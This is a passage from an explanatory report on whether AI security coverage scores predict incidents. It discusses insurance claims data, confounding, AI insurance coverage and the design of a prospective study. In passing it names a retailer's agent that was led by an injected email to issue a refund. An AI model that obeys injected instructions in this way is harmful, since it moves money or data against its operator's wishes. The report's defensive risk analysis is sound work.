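In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, compared clients' questionnaire answers with their claims. *Hardening*, which means removing unnecessary functions and applying secure settings to computers, had the strongest association with fewer incidents. Organizations that used automated hardening were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, had a much weaker association. Even organizations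 that used it for all remote access, all administrators and all sensitive data were only about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident.

This is encouraging for control questionnaires, but less so for a plain coverage percentage. If one control is associated with a sixfold difference and another with a difference of less than half, a score that gives each one point loses most of the useful information. The multifactor authentication result also shows why scope matters, since a company that protects only some of its logins would truthfully tick the same box as one that protects all of them.

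The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organization has five basic kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection from malware. The government reports that organizations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls probably don't account for the whole difference, because organizations choose whether to seek certification, and the ones that do are likely to be more careful in general. They may also be smaller or use simpler systems. Claims also undercount incidents, since companies don't claim for losses below their policy's excess.

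The Marsh McLennan results have similar problems. Clients described their own controls, and they knew the answers could affect their premiums. Companies that harden their computers probably do many other things well, so other controls may explain part of the sixfold difference attributed to hardening.

#### When more security goes with more incidents

Confounding can also make security look harmful. Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed the field in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021) and found that simple comparisons can show more compromises at organizations that spend more on security or update their software more. Larger and more attractive targets spend more on security, but attackers also go after them more often. When studies accounted for organizations' exposure and attractiveness to attackers, better security was associated with fewer compromises, especially when the studies measured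 security in several ways.

An invented example shows how this could happen with AI coverage. Suppose high coverage reduces the yearly incident rate for every kind of company:

| | Low coverage | High coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with few agents | 4% | 2% |
| Companies with many agents | 20% | 12% |

Companies with many agents are more likely to hire a team that raises coverage. If they make up 80% of the high-coverage group and 20% of the low-coverage group, the overall rates are:

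- High coverage: 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%
- Low coverage: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4% = 7.2%

Someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that coverage causes incidents.

Better detection can hide a benefit of coverage in the same way. Suppose companies with high coverage have incidents at a true rate of 5% a year and notice 90% of them, while companies with low coverage have them at a rate of 10% and notice 45%. Both groups would record a rate of 4.5%. This problem is hard to avoid because many of the controls in a matrix are for detection.

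### The closest evidence for AI

No published study appears to have scored organizations' AI coverage on one date and counted their AI incidents afterwards. The nearest thing is IBM's 2026 breach study. Its figures (40% of organizations used AI access controls, but 92% of those with an AI breach lacked proper ones) imply roughly these rates:

| | Organizations | AI breach | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
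| With AI access controls | 241 | 10 | 4% |
| Without them | 361 | 110 | 30% |

The sevenfold difference can't support a claim that coverage predicts incidents. The calculation treats two differently worded survey questions as equivalent. All 602 organizations had also suffered some kind of breach, so the table omits those that avoided one, perhaps because of their controls.

The most serious problem is that respondents described their controls after the breach. Someone whose model has just leaked data is likely to decide that its access controls weren't "proper". If 30 of the 110 organizations in the second row had controls and said otherwise only because of the breach, the rates become 15% and 24%, and the ratio between them falls from seven to about 1.6. The breach couldn't have affected a score recorded before it happened.

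The comparison of detection products described earlier doesn't fill the gap either, because it examined the products' rules and not what happened to the companies that bought them.

### What insurers cover

Insurers are well placed to produce the missing evidence because they collect information about controls and later see the claims. Most haven't had much time to do this for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 insurance products and endorsements that expressly cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, but most of the others on the list date from 2024 or later.

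The study has a coverage matrix of its own, in which "coverage" means insurance instead of security controls. It compares 55 AI threats, many of them from the OWASP lists, with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Three people coded each cell independently from public materials:

| Position | Cells | Share of all 1,430 | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
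| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent (neither clearly covered nor excluded) | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Expressly excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not relevant | 969 | 67.8% | |

Insurers cover 17% or 53% of the matrix, depending on the denominator. Leung and colleagues prefer the 53% figure because many cells make no sense, such as the one pairing a deepfake policy with a model that slowly becomes less accurate.

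Both figures are upper limits because a cell counts as covered if an insurer's public materials name the threat or use wording broad enough to include it, even though the contract might be narrower. This is the insurance equivalent of claimed coverage. Leung and colleagues state that their numbers don't show what an insurer would pay.

Several of the retailer's problems appear in the matrix, with very different answers:

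- *A wrong answer from the model.* Eight products expressly cover this, which makes it one of the best-insured threats. The mistaken refund might qualify, depending on the policy.
- *A flood of long emails that runs up costs.* Policies are mostly silent.
- *The free chatbot that two employees use without approval.* No product covers it, and several policies exclude it.
- *An agent with all three abilities in Willison's check (private data, untrusted content and outside communication).* No product expressly covers or excludes this combination. Leung and colleagues argue that a company should change the design before looking for insurance.

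An ordinary cyber policy might not clearly cover the injected refund either. It may require "unauthorized access" to a computer system, and emailing an address that accepts mail from anyone may not count.

This matrix doesn't measure which threats cause losses. An insurer may cover a threat because it expects few claims, customers ask for cover, or a competitor offers it. It may exclude a threat because it has no data on it. Some insurers cover threats that others exclude, so an exclusion doesn't show that a threat is too dangerous to insure.

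The insurer AIUC ties its AI liability policy to an audit under its own standard, AIUC-1. If AIUC keeps the audit results and later compares them with claims, it could test whether the audited controls predict losses. Its customers would be an unusual group, since they all chose to be audited, but their scores would be recorded before the claims.

Many companies rent models from the same few suppliers, so one supplier's failure could cause losses at thousands of them at once. Leung and colleagues also identify this as a problem for both insurers and researchers. No public product in the study covers the combined losses an insurer would then face.

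### Designing the missing test

Researchers could test directly whether coverage predicts incidents by scoring a group of organizations on coverage, waiting a year and counting each one's incidents. Whether the result would be meaningful depends on the details of the test.

1. *Fix the threats and the scoring rules.* Every organization uses the same release of the same list. Otherwise a company could improve its score by merging rows.
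2. *Record three scores for each organization.* Claimed, deployed and tested coverage are competing predictors, and the study can show which of them is worth the cost of collecting.
3. *Use outside assessors, and lock the scores before the year begins.* Nobody can then revise a score after an incident.
4. *Define an incident in advance.* For the retailer, it might be any event in which the agent sends money or personal data to someone who shouldn't have it. Incidents that fit no row in the list count too.
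5. *Measure exposure.* This includes the number of agents, what they can do, how many messages from outsiders they read, and the size and industry of the company.
6. *Measure detection.* The researchers stage the same few harmless incidents at every company and see how many its staff notice.
7. *Hide the scores from the people who classify the incidents.*

Step 6 deals with the detection problem. If one group notices 90% of staged incidents and the other notices 45%, the researchers can divide each group's recorded incident rate by its detection rate. In the earlier example, where both groups recorded 4.5%, this would recover the actual rates of 5% and 10%.

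#### How many organizations it would take

Suppose organizations with high coverage have a 5% chance of an incident in a year and those with low coverage have a 10% chance. The number needed in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level), and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists (the power). The formula gives about 435 organizations per group, or 870 in total, with around 22 incidents expected in one group and 44 in the other.

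The number changes a great deal with the rates:

| Low coverage | High coverage | Organizations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 199 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 10% | 8% | 3,213 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,319 |
| 10% | 0.8% | 94 |

The last row uses the 92% reduction reported for Cyber Essentials. If AI controls had an effect that large, a study of fewer than 200 organizations should detect it. If the reduction were a fifth, as in the third row, the study would need more than 6,000. Serious incidents are rarer than minor ones, so a study that counted only large losses would also need thousands of organizations.

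Shared suppliers raise the required sample sizes because incidents at companies with the same supplier aren't independent. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of companies that share a supplier and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 companies per supplier and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, so each group needs about 862 companies instead of 435. Recruiting customers of many suppliers would help more than recruiting more customers of one.

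#### What would count as a good prediction

A coverage score should improve on predictions made from a company's size and exposure alone. An insurer can already guess that a company with 50 agents has more incidents than a company with one. The researchers should first predict incidents from size and exposure, then add the coverage score and see whether the predictions improve for companies that weren't used to build the model.

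One convenient measure is the probability that a random organization that had an incident has a lower coverage score than a random one that didn't, counting ties as half. A useless score would get 50%, and a perfect one 100%. If claimed coverage got 52% and tested coverage 70%, buyers and auditors would have a good reason to stop asking suppliers for claimed coverage.

The same data could also be used to compare rows within one company. If the retailer has controls for four threats and none for the fifth, the researchers could check whether a disproportionate share of its incidents come from the fifth. This comparison holds the company's size, staff and monitoring constant. But teams tend to put controls where they expect attacks, so covered rows may have more incidents even when the controls work. The researchers would therefore need to record the expected number of attacks for each row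 in advance.

Even a careful study of this kind would show only that coverage predicts incidents, not that raising it prevents them. Testing prevention requires assigning the controls at random. It would be wrong to withhold basic protection for an experiment, but few organizations can add every control at once, so researchers could randomize who gets them first. For example, an insurer could offer 900 customers free help installing approval limits and filters, with a randomly chosen half receiving it in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Comparing the two groups' incident rates over the first six months would then estimate the controls' effect. Because six months would see only about half as many incidents as a full year, the insurer would need roughly twice as many customers, or would have to make the second group wait a year.
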